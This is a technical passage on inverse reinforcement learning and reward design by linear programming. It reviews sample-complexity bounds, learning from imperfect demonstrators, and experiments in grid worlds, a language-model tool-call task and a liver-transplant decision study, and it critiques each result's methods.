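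The number of states, n, is squared in n²k because the observer has to learn a distribution over next states for each state and action. In the proof of the lower bound, every action except the expert's makes about half of the next states slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with n, and a reward can be chosen to expose any of them. For example, suppose there are 10 next states and each estimated probability is off by 0.01, half of them too high. If the next states' values are +1 where the estimate is too high and −1 where it is too low, the errors add up to 0.1. If the values are ±1 but unrelated to the pattern, the errors mostly cancel and leave about 0.03.

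Earlier bounds have only one factor of n because they compare a fixed reference reward from each set, rather than the worst one, with the nearest reward in the other set. Metelli and colleagues give the bound as γ²nk/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for the 2021 paper by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, which uses a simulator and discounted rewards. For Lindner and colleagues, whose observer can explore only by acting in the environment, they give H⁵nk/ε². They also note that Lindner and colleagues' method may return rewards outside the allowed range.

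### Whether the inverse problem is harder

Without a simulator, an observer may never reach some states, so requiring accuracy everywhere makes little sense. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore weight errors by how often a policy visits each state. They start from the explicit form, which turns any values V and penalties ζ into a feasible reward. Each choice of V and ζ gives one reward with the true transition probabilities and expert actions, and another with their estimates. The error is the largest average difference between a policy's values under these two rewards, over all choices of V and ζ. They also construct problems in which Lindner and colleagues' measure of error is 0 but theirs is 1.

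The algorithm subtracts an additional penalty, larger for actions with less data, from each action's reward. With high probability, this keeps the estimated reward from exceeding the true one. Without this penalty, an agent trained on the estimate might prefer a poorly sampled action only because its reward was overestimated. If the estimate never exceeds the true reward and is accurate to within ε for a truly optimal policy, then a policy that is optimal for the estimate is at most ε worse than optimal under the true reward.

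The table gives the order of each bound when V and ζ are unrestricted, leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that matter only for large ε. The first row is in simulator queries, and the other two are in episodes of H steps.

| Source of data | Enough | Necessary for some problems |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | H³nk(n + log(1/δ))/ε² | H³nk(n + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Exploration | H⁴n²k/ε² | H³nk × min(n,k)/ε² |
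| Fixed data | H⁴n²C/ε² | H²nC × min(n,k)/ε² |

The constant C measures how well the data cover the policy of interest. It is large if that policy often visits states and actions that are rare in the data, and at most 1 if the policy is that of a deterministic expert who generated the data. In the last two rows, the bounds match up to powers of H, but only when there are at least as many actions as states. With 100 states and 4 actions, they differ by a further factor of 25. The exploration result also requires ε to be at most H⁻⁹(nk)⁻⁶, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps.

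Zhao and colleagues conclude that the inverse problem is "no harder than standard RL" in the fixed-data setting, apart from a factor that can be as large as n. This factor arises because the estimate must be accurate for all values V at once. Learning the whole feasible set is therefore about as hard as preparing to plan for any reward, which can take far more data than planning for a single known reward.

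### Data from part of the environment

A fixed dataset may contain no examples of some actions, and collecting more data with the same policy does not help. Lazzati and colleagues first studied this problem in a February 2024 paper. They distinguish rewards that are feasible whatever the unseen transitions are from rewards that are feasible for at least one possible set of those transitions.

Suppose all the data come from an expert who starts in s0 and always stays there. Let x0 and y0 be the rewards for staying and switching in s0, and let M be the larger of the two rewards in s1. The expert earns 10x0. The observer has never seen a switch, so there are two extreme cases to consider:

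- If switching leaves the agent in s0, the expert is optimal when y0 ≤ x0.
- If switching leads to s1 and the agent can remain there earning M, the expert is optimal when y0 + 9M ≤ 10x0.

A reward is certainly feasible if it satisfies both inequalities and possibly feasible if it satisfies at least one. When x0 = 0.5, y0 = 0, and the rewards are 1 for staying in s1 and 0 for leaving it, only the first inequality holds. This reward is possibly feasible, but in the true stay-or-switch environment the agent would do better by moving to s1. When x0 = 0.5, y0 = 1, and both rewards in s1 are −1, only the second inequality holds. The expert is optimal under this reward, but the data are not enough to prove it.

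The true feasible set therefore contains every certainly feasible reward and lies within the possibly feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues state these inclusions in reverse, but their definitions imply the order given here.

The inequality y0 ≤ x0 is an instance of what they call a "bitter lesson". If all the data come from a deterministic expert, every certainly feasible reward gives the expert's action the highest immediate reward in each state it visits. Such a reward cannot explain why an expert would give up immediate reward for a later benefit. The observer needs data on other actions to justify inferring that the expert is making this trade.

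### Why the whole set is out of reach in large environments

All the bounds for feasible sets grow with the number of states. Ordinary reinforcement learning can avoid this growth if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a few known features, but Lazzati and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough to avoid it when learning the feasible set.

The proof uses a one-step task with n possible starting states and two actions, a1 and a2. The only feature is 1 for a1 and 0 for a2, so the reward is θ, a number between −1 and 1, for taking a1 and 0 for taking a2. If the expert takes a1 in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes a2 in even one state, both actions must be optimal, so θ must be 0. An observer who has not seen the expert act in every state cannot tell these cases apart, and therefore needs at least n expert samples.

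The difficulty lies in the expert's policy. When that policy is known in every state, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) bounds the error in the feasible set in terms of the number of features instead of the number of states.

But the observer has to detect a tiny difference. With θ = 1 and a million equally likely starting states, an expert who takes a2 in one of them loses a millionth of the available reward. The feasible set changes abruptly when the loss rises from zero to a millionth.

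### Scoring a reward by the expert's shortfall

Lazzati and colleagues therefore score each reward by how far the expert's value falls below the highest value any policy can achieve under that reward. This difference is the duality gap that the earlier linear program sets to zero. Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over a cake. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake scores 0.01, while one of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake scores 1. Neither reward is feasible, but the first is much closer to explaining the choice.

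The algorithm in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* explores the environment once, without any reward. Given a reward afterwards, it estimates the best achievable value from the exploration data and the expert's value from the average return of the expert's trajectories. It accepts the reward if the difference is at most a threshold Δ. In a general finite environment, it needs on the order of H³nk(n + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes, and the paper proves a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. With d features, it needs on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, which does not depend on the number of states.

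The expert's side is cheaper still if the rewards to be tested are few and fixed in advance. To estimate the expert's value under each of m rewards to within ε/2, with a failure probability of at most δ/2, it is enough to observe

(8H²/ε²) × ln(4m/δ)

trajectories. For one reward, 10 steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 14,000, however many states there are. Lazzati and colleagues print 2 instead of 8, which would be correct if returns had a range of H. Rewards between −1 and 1 give them a range of 2H.

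When Δ is above zero, the algorithm accepts rewards under which the expert is not optimal, and an agent trained on the first reward in the example would choose the cake. *Reward Compatibility* defends this by noting that Δ = 0 gives the exact feasible set, while a positive Δ enlarges the set by a controlled amount to make learning efficient. If the estimated scores are accurate to within ε, accepting only estimates up to Δ − ε excludes every reward whose true score exceeds Δ, and accepting estimates up to Δ + ε includes every reward whose true score is at most Δ.

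This answer suits an observer with limited data, who cannot verify exact optimality anyway. It is less helpful to a designer who needs one particular policy to be optimal, because a small score does not identify the best policy. The score also depends on the size of the reward. In the stay-or-switch environment, if no reward exceeds c in absolute value, no policy can fall short of the optimum by more than 20c. With Δ = 0.1, every reward whose entries lie between −0.005 and 0.005 therefore passes the test, whichever policies it makes optimal. The threshold is informative only when combined with a fixed reward scale or a margin.

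### Imperfect demonstrators

Suboptimal demonstrators can shrink the feasible set of rewards if we know roughly how far they fall short, but this may not make the set easier to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) studies an optimal expert together with others whose shortfall has a known upper bound, and proves that some problems still need on the order of n²k/(ε²(1−γ)²) samples. This has the same form as Metelli and colleagues' bound for unchanging transition probabilities, with 1/(1−γ) in place of H.

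Kim and colleagues do without the optimal expert. With rewards again non-negative and summing to 1, they apply the relaxed zero-gap condition from the dual form to each demonstrator i, whose visits d_i are scaled to sum to 1 and whose shortfall is at most ε_i:

(1−γ)v(s0) − d_i · R ≤ ε_i.

The same auxiliary values v work for all the demonstrators, because the best achievable value under R does not depend on who is demonstrating. Each new demonstrator therefore adds one inequality and no unknowns. If we estimate the visits with absolute errors that add up to e, the left side changes by at most e/2, so increasing ε_i by e/2 keeps every reward that the exact constraint allows.

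A new constraint can never enlarge the set of remaining rewards. It makes the set strictly smaller exactly when some remaining reward gives the new demonstrator a shortfall above its declared bound ε'. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check:

ε' < α/m,

where m is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of the new demonstrator's visits that fall outside those pairs. The proof uses a reward of 1/m on each of the m pairs. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but the new one loses α/m. If earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs and the new one spends 30% of its visits elsewhere, a declared bound below 0.015 is enough.

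These results are useful only if the declared bounds are true. Kim and colleagues assume that no bound excludes any of the target rewards, the ones they hope to recover. Suppose the true reward is 1 for staying in s1 and 0 otherwise. The policy π22, which always switches, earns 0, while the best policy earns 0.9 after scaling. If we declare that π22 falls short of the best policy by at most 0.5, the program excludes the true reward, and more demonstrations cannot restore it. The exact linear program always has a solution, because a constant reward satisfies every bound, so solving it does not reveal the false bound.

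When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking validation performance and constraint violations.

### When imperfect demonstrations recover the target

The optimal policy is not demonstrated. Kim and colleagues measure success by this policy's largest shortfall under any remaining reward, which they call the gap. A gap of zero means that every remaining reward makes the policy optimal, though other rewards that make it optimal may be missing.

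Their first recovery theorem says that the gap is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

for any weighted average d of the demonstrators' visits, where ε is the same weighted average of their declared bounds and ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The shortfall is linear in the visits, so the mixture d falls short by at most ε. Moving from d to d* then changes the value by at most the distance between them. Half the distance would be enough, because both sets of visits sum to 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is informative when some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost optimally.

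The second theorem is meant for demonstrators who are all far from optimal but cover different parts of the task. Suppose that for every reward R under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ (now an accuracy, not a probability), there is a demonstrator i and a reward R' that makes the optimal policy optimal, such that

(R − R') · (d* − d_i) > 0,

and demonstrator i's shortfall under R' lies between ε_i − δ and ε_i. Then the gap is at most δ. The second condition requires the declared bound to be nearly exact under R'. The first says that the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator is larger under R than under R'. Adding this larger lead to the optimal policy's own shortfall under R puts demonstrator i above its bound, so the program excludes R.

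Demonstrators with complementary mistakes can help, as in the alternating environment. Let the target be π11 and the demonstrators be π12 and π21, each wrong in a different state. The true reward is 0.3 for a1 and 0.2 for a2 in both states, so the demonstrators fall short by 0.047 and 0.053, and we declare a bound of 0.06 on each shortfall. With π12 alone, the gap is 0.48, because nothing rules out a large reward for a2 in s1. Adding π21 reduces the gap to 0.12. The first theorem gives only 1.007, because no mixture of the two demonstrators comes close to the target.

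The second theorem does not explain the improvement either, because its condition fails for any reward paid only for an action the target never takes. Under such a reward R, the target earns nothing, so R · (d* − d_i) cannot be positive. Under R', the target is optimal, so R' · (d* − d_i) cannot be negative, and the difference the theorem requires is never above zero. The theorem therefore applies only if δ is at least the largest share of visits that any policy can give to an action the target avoids. In this example that share is 0.526, for a2 in s0, and no allowed reward makes π11 fall short by more than that anyway.

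For a small environment, we can compute the gap with linear programs. For each competing policy with visits d, we solve one that maximizes (d − d*) · R over the remaining rewards, and the gap is the largest result. In the example, the gap is 0.12 and comes from π22, which takes the wrong action in both states. This calculation requires the target's visits, so we can use it to test the method on a known task, but an observer without an optimal demonstrator cannot use it to find the gap.

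## Experiments: rewards designed by linear programs and rewards recovered from behaviour

Researchers mostly test these programs in small artificial environments where they know the target policy or the true reward. For reward design, they have measured how often a suitable reward exists and how quickly an agent learns from it. For inverse reinforcement learning, they compare the recovered reward with the true one or check whether it makes a known policy optimal.

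### How often a suitable reward exists

In 2021, Abel and colleagues estimated the share of sets of acceptable policies that a Markov reward can realize. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets and ran Algorithm 1 on each, once for equal realization and once for range realization. By default, the environment had 4 states, 3 actions, γ = 0.95 and randomly drawn transition probabilities, and each set contained two policies. They varied six factors one at a time: the number of actions, the number of states, γ, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and the "spread" of the set, which measures how much its policies differ.

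The share was below 100% in nearly all cases, and it fell as the sets became larger or more spread out. In many cases, Abel and colleagues could make the acceptable policies better than all others but could not make them as good as each other. They caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they sampled.

Two policies form a realizable set only if they differ in exactly one state. In the default setting, each of the 81 policies has 80 possible partners, and 8 of them differ from it in one state. If every policy reaches every state, a random pair is realizable with probability 10%, so 200 draws should produce about 20 successes. The share of realizable pairs should be 27% with 2 actions and 4.7% with 4 actions, and 23% with 3 states and 4.1% with 5 states. Changing γ should have no effect.

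The theory also accounts for the effect of spread, which Abel and colleagues call the most striking trend. They start from a random policy and build the next by flipping a weighted coin in each state and replacing the action with a random one on heads. Suppose the set has two policies and each replacement is drawn independently from all three actions. The two policies then differ in at most one state with probability 100% when the coin never lands heads, 59% when it is fair and 11% when it always lands heads.

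The separation between the two criteria is harder to explain, because equal and range realization should accept exactly the same pairs. If both policies reach every state and differ in one, the set has an equal realization. If either misses a state, the set leaves out a policy with the same visits, so it has neither kind of realization. The criteria do differ for larger sets. For 4 states and 3 actions, with every state reached, the realizable shares are:

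| Number of acceptable policies | Equal realization | Range realization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.13% | at most 2.4% |
| 79 | 0% | 10% |
| 80 | 0% | 100% |

Among sets of three policies, the share that are connected limits the share that have a range realization. The last two rows follow from reversing the sign of the reward, which turns the worst policies into the best. A set therefore has a range realization exactly when the set of remaining policies has one.

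One sentence in the appendix gives a default set size of two policies, while another describes first drawing the size at random between 1 and the total number of policies. Averaging over all sizes from 1 to 81 would give success rates of about 4% for range realization and 2.6% for equal realization, or roughly 8 and 5 successes in 200 draws. Neither description would lead us to expect a clear separation at the default setting, so it is unclear which settings produced it.

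Rounding error may have contributed. Abel and colleagues drew transition probabilities from a distribution that often puts nearly all the weight on one next state. Some policies then visit a state so rarely that a solver can hardly distinguish the largest margin from zero.

### Learning from a designed reward

Abel and colleagues also trained an agent on a reward from their program. The environment was a textbook 4 × 3 grid with one wall, a goal cell and a fire cell. Reaching the goal or the fire ends the episode. With probability 0.35, the agent slips and moves at right angles to the direction it chose. The set of acceptable policies contained two very cautious ones. Next to the fire, they choose a safe direction and rely on slips to make progress.

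The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and updates it after every step. Each of the 50 runs had 250 episodes of 10 steps, and the agent explored by taking a random action 20% of the time. Abel and colleagues compared the designed reward with the usual reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching the fire. After each episode, they scored how closely the agent's preferred actions matched the nearer of the two acceptable policies, counting only states the agent's own policy would visit. A score of 1 meant a perfect match.

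With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward, it learned more slowly and levelled off slightly below 1.

This score favors the designed reward because the program built it from the same two policies. The usual reward makes other policies optimal, so an agent could learn from it perfectly and still score below 1. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the final difference reflects two objectives, neither necessarily better.

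The difference in speed is also hard to interpret, partly because the episodes were short. The goal is at least five moves from the start, and the agent makes five moves in a row without slipping only 12% of the time. The usual reward gives the agent no information until it reaches the goal or the fire.

### Rewards chosen for fast learning

A fairer comparison of learning speed uses rewards that all make the same policy optimal. Sowerby and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in the same grid, with a slip probability of 0.2. They drew about 10 million random state-only rewards and kept the 5,000 (0.05%) that made a chosen target policy optimal. They ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps with each reward and counted the steps on which the agent's preferred action matched the target's.

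The counts differed considerably, even though an agent that learned perfectly would follow the same policy under any of these rewards. The agent learned reliably fast from rewards with a low subjective discount, which is how low the discount factor can go before the target policy stops being optimal. The correlation between subjective discount and learning speed was not perfect.

The lowest subjective discount found in the random search was about 0.55, whereas the linear program reduced it to effectively zero. The program's reward was −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for the fire (called lava in the paper). Sowerby and colleagues compared this reward with the original, which was −0.04, 1 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent preferred the target policy's action an average of 88,364 times with the new reward and 83,666 times with the original, across 100 runs.

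Sowerby and colleagues solved the program for a range of subjective discount factors γ' and found that the agent learned fastest from the reward designed for an intermediate γ', rather than the lowest possible one. They suggest that a moderate subjective discount acts as a kind of regularization, a restriction that makes a learner less sensitive to errors in its estimates.

Another possible explanation is the size of the action gap. With one reward each for steps, goal and lava, every cell near the bottom-left corner has the same reward, and the nearest cell with a different reward is four moves away. At γ' = 0.1, discounting multiplies any difference in reward by at most 0.1⁴, so the action gap in that corner cannot exceed about 0.0002. The program maximizes the smaller of the gaps under γ and γ'. Once the gap under γ' reaches its limit, the objective does not improve if the gap under γ,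 the discount factor the agent uses, gets wider. Sowerby and colleagues require a gap of at least 0.01 to limit this problem, but their experiment does not show which explanation is right.

They also compared several rewards in the chain of 60 states, where the agent starts at one end and the goal is at the other:

| Reward | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | none |
| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.9249 |
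| 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.9238 |
| The same, but −0.7 at every third state | 0.9510 |
| The same, but rising rewards at every third state | 0.8232 |
| A separate reward for every state | 0.2128 |

The program produced the rewards in the third row and the last two rows. The agent learned at a similar speed from the second and third rewards, and faster from both than from the first. Learning was slower with the constant subgoal reward of −0.7 than with no subgoals, and much faster with the rising subgoal rewards than with the constant one.

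The value of 0.9510 for the constant subgoals is above the environment's discount factor of 0.95, which the definition does not allow. At the first subgoal, stepping back once and then returning lowers the agent's discounted reward by only 0.0041, less than the required gap of 0.01. The gap reaches 0.01 only at a discount factor of 0.951. By going back and forth, the agent can collect the milder −0.7 on every second step instead of every third, so doing so is almost as good as moving on. Rising rewards make each subgoal more attractive than the previous one.

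Exploration may also explain part of the results. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of agents that start with a table of zeros. If only the goal gives a reward, such an agent wanders at random until it finds the goal, which can take time exponential in the number of states. A penalty on every step makes actions it has tried look worse than untried ones, so it explores more systematically. The advantage of step penalties in the chain therefore need not come from their lower subjective discount.

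Giving each state its own reward did not guarantee fast learning either. Sowerby and colleagues tested a second reward of this kind, chosen to have an action gap near zero, and the agent learned much more slowly from it than from the linear program's reward.

### Early tests of reward recovery

An experimenter can test inverse reinforcement learning by choosing a reward, computing an optimal policy for it, and giving the program only the policy and the environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* introduced such tests in 2000. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5 reimplements three of them and describes their design.

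The first test uses a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and has to reach the upper-right corner, where it stays. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The true reward is nonzero only at the goal. The Gradient reproduces the rewards recovered with different L1 penalties. The Shaz-5 reimplementation recovered a reward close to the true one from a trained agent's policy.

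This success depends partly on a selection rule that favours rewards like the true one. Suppose the true reward had instead been −1 in the 24 other cells and 0 at the goal. Adding 1 everywhere gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and leaves every comparison between policies unchanged. The absolute rewards sum to 24 before the change and 1 after it, so a program that penalizes this sum would select the second reward whichever one was true.

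The second test is the mountain-car task, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The state, made up of the car's position and velocity, is continuous, so the program fits the reward as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of the position. The true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal, and the fitted reward captures this structure.

In the third test, the program is given only sampled trajectories instead of the whole policy. The environment is a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each action moves the agent by 0.2 plus noise. The true reward is 1 in a 0.2 × 0.2 corner region and 0 elsewhere. Shaz-5 describes the solutions as reasonable but gives no measure of their error.

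### Demonstrators who each know part of the task

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues tested whether imperfect demonstrators can together provide enough information to recover a useful reward. Their environment is a 20 × 20 grid with a terminal cell in one corner and 20 portals, each of which carries the agent from an entrance to an exit. The agent starts in a random cell. It can move in four directions or take a fifth action, which uses a portal if there is one and otherwise leaves the agent in place.

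The optimal policy makes the correct choice at every portal entrance. A demonstrator makes the correct choice only at the portals it knows, and otherwise follows the best route through the grid without portals. Kim and colleagues considered two cases:

- In the first, demonstrator k knows portals 1 to k, so each new demonstrator is better than the last, and the twentieth is optimal.
- In the second, demonstrator k knows only portal k, so the demonstrators stay equally limited but together cover more portals.

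They recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator and assumed that every demonstrator falls short of the optimum by at most 0.1. Their linear program has 2,400 unknowns, one for each of the 2,000 state-action pairs and one for each of the 400 cells. It maximizes the difference between the demonstrators' average return and a baseline policy's return.

The comparison method was maximum-entropy inference. It assumes that demonstrators choose actions at random, with the probability of an action growing exponentially with its value, and selects the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely. Kim and colleagues then measured how far the true optimal policy falls short under each recovered reward. The table gives averages over 20 random maps:

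| Case and method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Better demonstrators, linear program | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Better demonstrators, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| More coverage only, linear program | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| More coverage only, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is the more important test, because no demonstrator comes close to knowing the whole task. At each portal, only one of the twenty demonstrators knows the correct choice. Maximum-entropy inference fits all the recorded choices at once, so the majority's mistakes dominate. The linear program limits each demonstrator's shortfall separately, and each limit applies no matter how many other demonstrators choose differently.

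A small example, simplified from one of Kim and colleagues' proofs, shows the difference. There is one state with two actions, a1 and a2, and a1 is truly better. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. One good demonstrator takes a1 90% of the time, with a declared shortfall of at most 0.1. Nine bad demonstrators always take a2, with a declared shortfall of at most 1, which excludes no possible reward. Maximum-entropy inference that treats all ten alike, with the same randomness as in the grid test, assigns the whole reward to a2. But the good demonstrator's constraint allows a2's reward to exceed a1's by at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

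The constraint limits the error but does not remove it. If the baseline chooses both actions equally often, the program's objective also favors a2, because most demonstrators take it. The program selects a reward of 0.444 for a1 and 0.556 for a2. The correct action, a1, falls short by only 0.11, but an agent trained on this reward would still choose a2. Similarly, an average shortfall of 0.043 in the grid does not guarantee that an agent trained on the recovered reward would choose correctly at the portals.

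Another weakness of the score is that a constant reward would get a perfect zero. The baseline objective discourages such rewards, but the score doesn't measure whether the recovered reward distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Training an agent on the recovered reward and evaluating it under the true one would test this directly.

The settings also matter. Kim and colleagues gave every demonstrator the same bound of 0.1, although in the first case their knowledge ranged from one portal to all twenty. They also used a single value for the randomness in the maximum-entropy model. With rewards that sum to 1 over 2,000 pairs, this value makes the model's choices nearly random under any widely spread reward. If no pair has a reward above 0.001, for example, action values differ by at most 0.02, and the model gives all actions almost the same probability. Maximum-entropy inference might do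 better with another value.

Stopping after 40 steps may also affect the linear program, because 13% of the discounted visits come later. By then, an optimal agent has reached the terminal cell from any start. If the estimated visits are not rescaled to make up for the missing ones, even an optimal demonstrator would appear to fall short by 0.13 under a reward paid only in that cell. The program would then exclude this reward because the apparent shortfall exceeds the declared bound of 0.1.

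### Scoring tool calls with a language model

Kim and colleagues also applied the approach to a language model, where there are too many states for a linear program to list. The tasks were arithmetic questions that require one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. The researchers built five artificial demonstrators that each know one tool. When a step requires any other tool, the demonstrator writes "unknown" in place of the tool's name, along with the correct numbers.

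They did not solve a linear program in this test. They added an output layer to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, so that it estimates the advantage of each action, and trained it on 2,000 tasks by gradient descent. The training loss has three parts:

- The first part favors a large difference in return between the demonstrators and a baseline that writes "unknown" at every step.
- The second adds a penalty when a demonstrator's estimated shortfall exceeds 0.1, and the penalty grows with the square of the excess.
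- The third adds a similar penalty when an estimated advantage is positive, since no action can be better than optimal.

The last two parts correspond to the constraints of the linear program. A solver must satisfy these constraints exactly, but training can violate them slightly if doing so increases the difference from the baseline. Training also checks the advantages only on actions that appear in the data. The guarantees for the linear program therefore do not carry over to the trained network.

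For each of 200 new tasks, Kim and colleagues compared the network's scores for two answers, one correct and one with a single wrong tool name. The win rate, which is the share of tasks in which the correct answer scored higher, averaged 0.702 for their method and 0.323 for maximum-entropy inference across the different numbers of demonstrators. Their method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five.

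Kim and colleagues compare these results with a win rate of 0.5, which they say a constant reward would get. Their formula counts ties as losses, so a constant reward would get 0, while random scores would get 0.5. The maximum-entropy result of 0.323 is below 0.5, so the network tended to score the wrong answer higher.

Part of the improvement may come from the baseline instead of the constraints. At any step, one of the five demonstrators names the correct tool and the other four write "unknown". Subtracting a baseline that always writes "unknown" emphasises the correct names. Maximum-entropy inference has no such baseline. Training with only the first part of the loss would show how much the constraints add.

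The test also measures only how the network ranks finished answers. Kim and colleagues did not train a model to produce high-scoring answers, because this extra stage could obscure the quality of the learned scores. Such a model might find answers that score highly for the wrong reasons, and comparing two prepared answers would not expose this problem.

### A patient's choice of when to have a transplant

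The true reward behind recorded human decisions is unknown. *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences* (Erkin, Bailey and colleagues, 2010) studies a patient with liver disease who has a living donor and can choose when to have the transplant. The state is the patient's MELD score, which measures the severity of the disease, and the actions are to have the transplant now or wait. The reward is measured in quality-adjusted life years, which give less weight to time in poor health.

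This patient chose the transplant earlier than would maximize life expectancy. Erkin and colleagues started from a reward that weights every expected day of life equally and looked for constrained changes that make the patient's decision optimal. This resembles finding the smallest reward edit, with life expectancy as the original reward. In the solution, the values after the transplant stayed the same, and the values before it fell below the number of expected days.

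Other solutions are possible. Suppose, hypothetically, that a transplant today gives the patient 4,000 expected days, while waiting a month gives 4,020, made up of the 30 days of waiting and 3,990 days after a later transplant. Choosing the transplant today is optimal if the month of waiting is worth at most 10 days in good health. It is also optimal if the patient values the days after an immediate transplant 0.5% more than the calculation assumes. Both changes satisfy the same inequality, so the finding that only the values before the transplant changed depends on how the method selects a solution.

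Erkin and colleagues suggest that the lower values before the transplant may reflect the patient's poor quality of life while waiting, or a wish to have the decision over with. *Optimal Liver Acceptance Policies for Risk-Sensitive Patients* (Batun, Schaefer and Roberts, 2010) examines another possible reason for early transplants, the patient's attitude to risk. A patient who dislikes uncertainty might choose the transplant early even if a day of waiting is worth as much as any other day. The basic inequalities cannot represent this explanation, because they are based on the assumption that people maximize an expected sum of rewards.

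The patient might also have expected the disease to progress faster than the model predicts. In the example, if the patient expected only 3,970 days after a later transplant, waiting would be no better than acting now, even with the same reward.

If the model's probabilities are correct and the patient maximizes expected reward, the decision rules out a reward that counts every day equally. It cannot show which of the remaining rewards is the patient's own or confirm the two assumptions. Decisions by similar patients who faced different risks from waiting could rule out some explanations, because a dislike of waiting and a fear of the disease progressing would then lead to different choices.

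Another option is to ask patients directly how they value different states of health. Erkin (2012), in *Eliciting Patient Preferences and Placing Expedited Organs*, argues that this has significant drawbacks because the questions are abstract. Even so, the answers could help distinguish a poor quality of life while waiting from a dislike of risk, which a single recorded decision cannot do.
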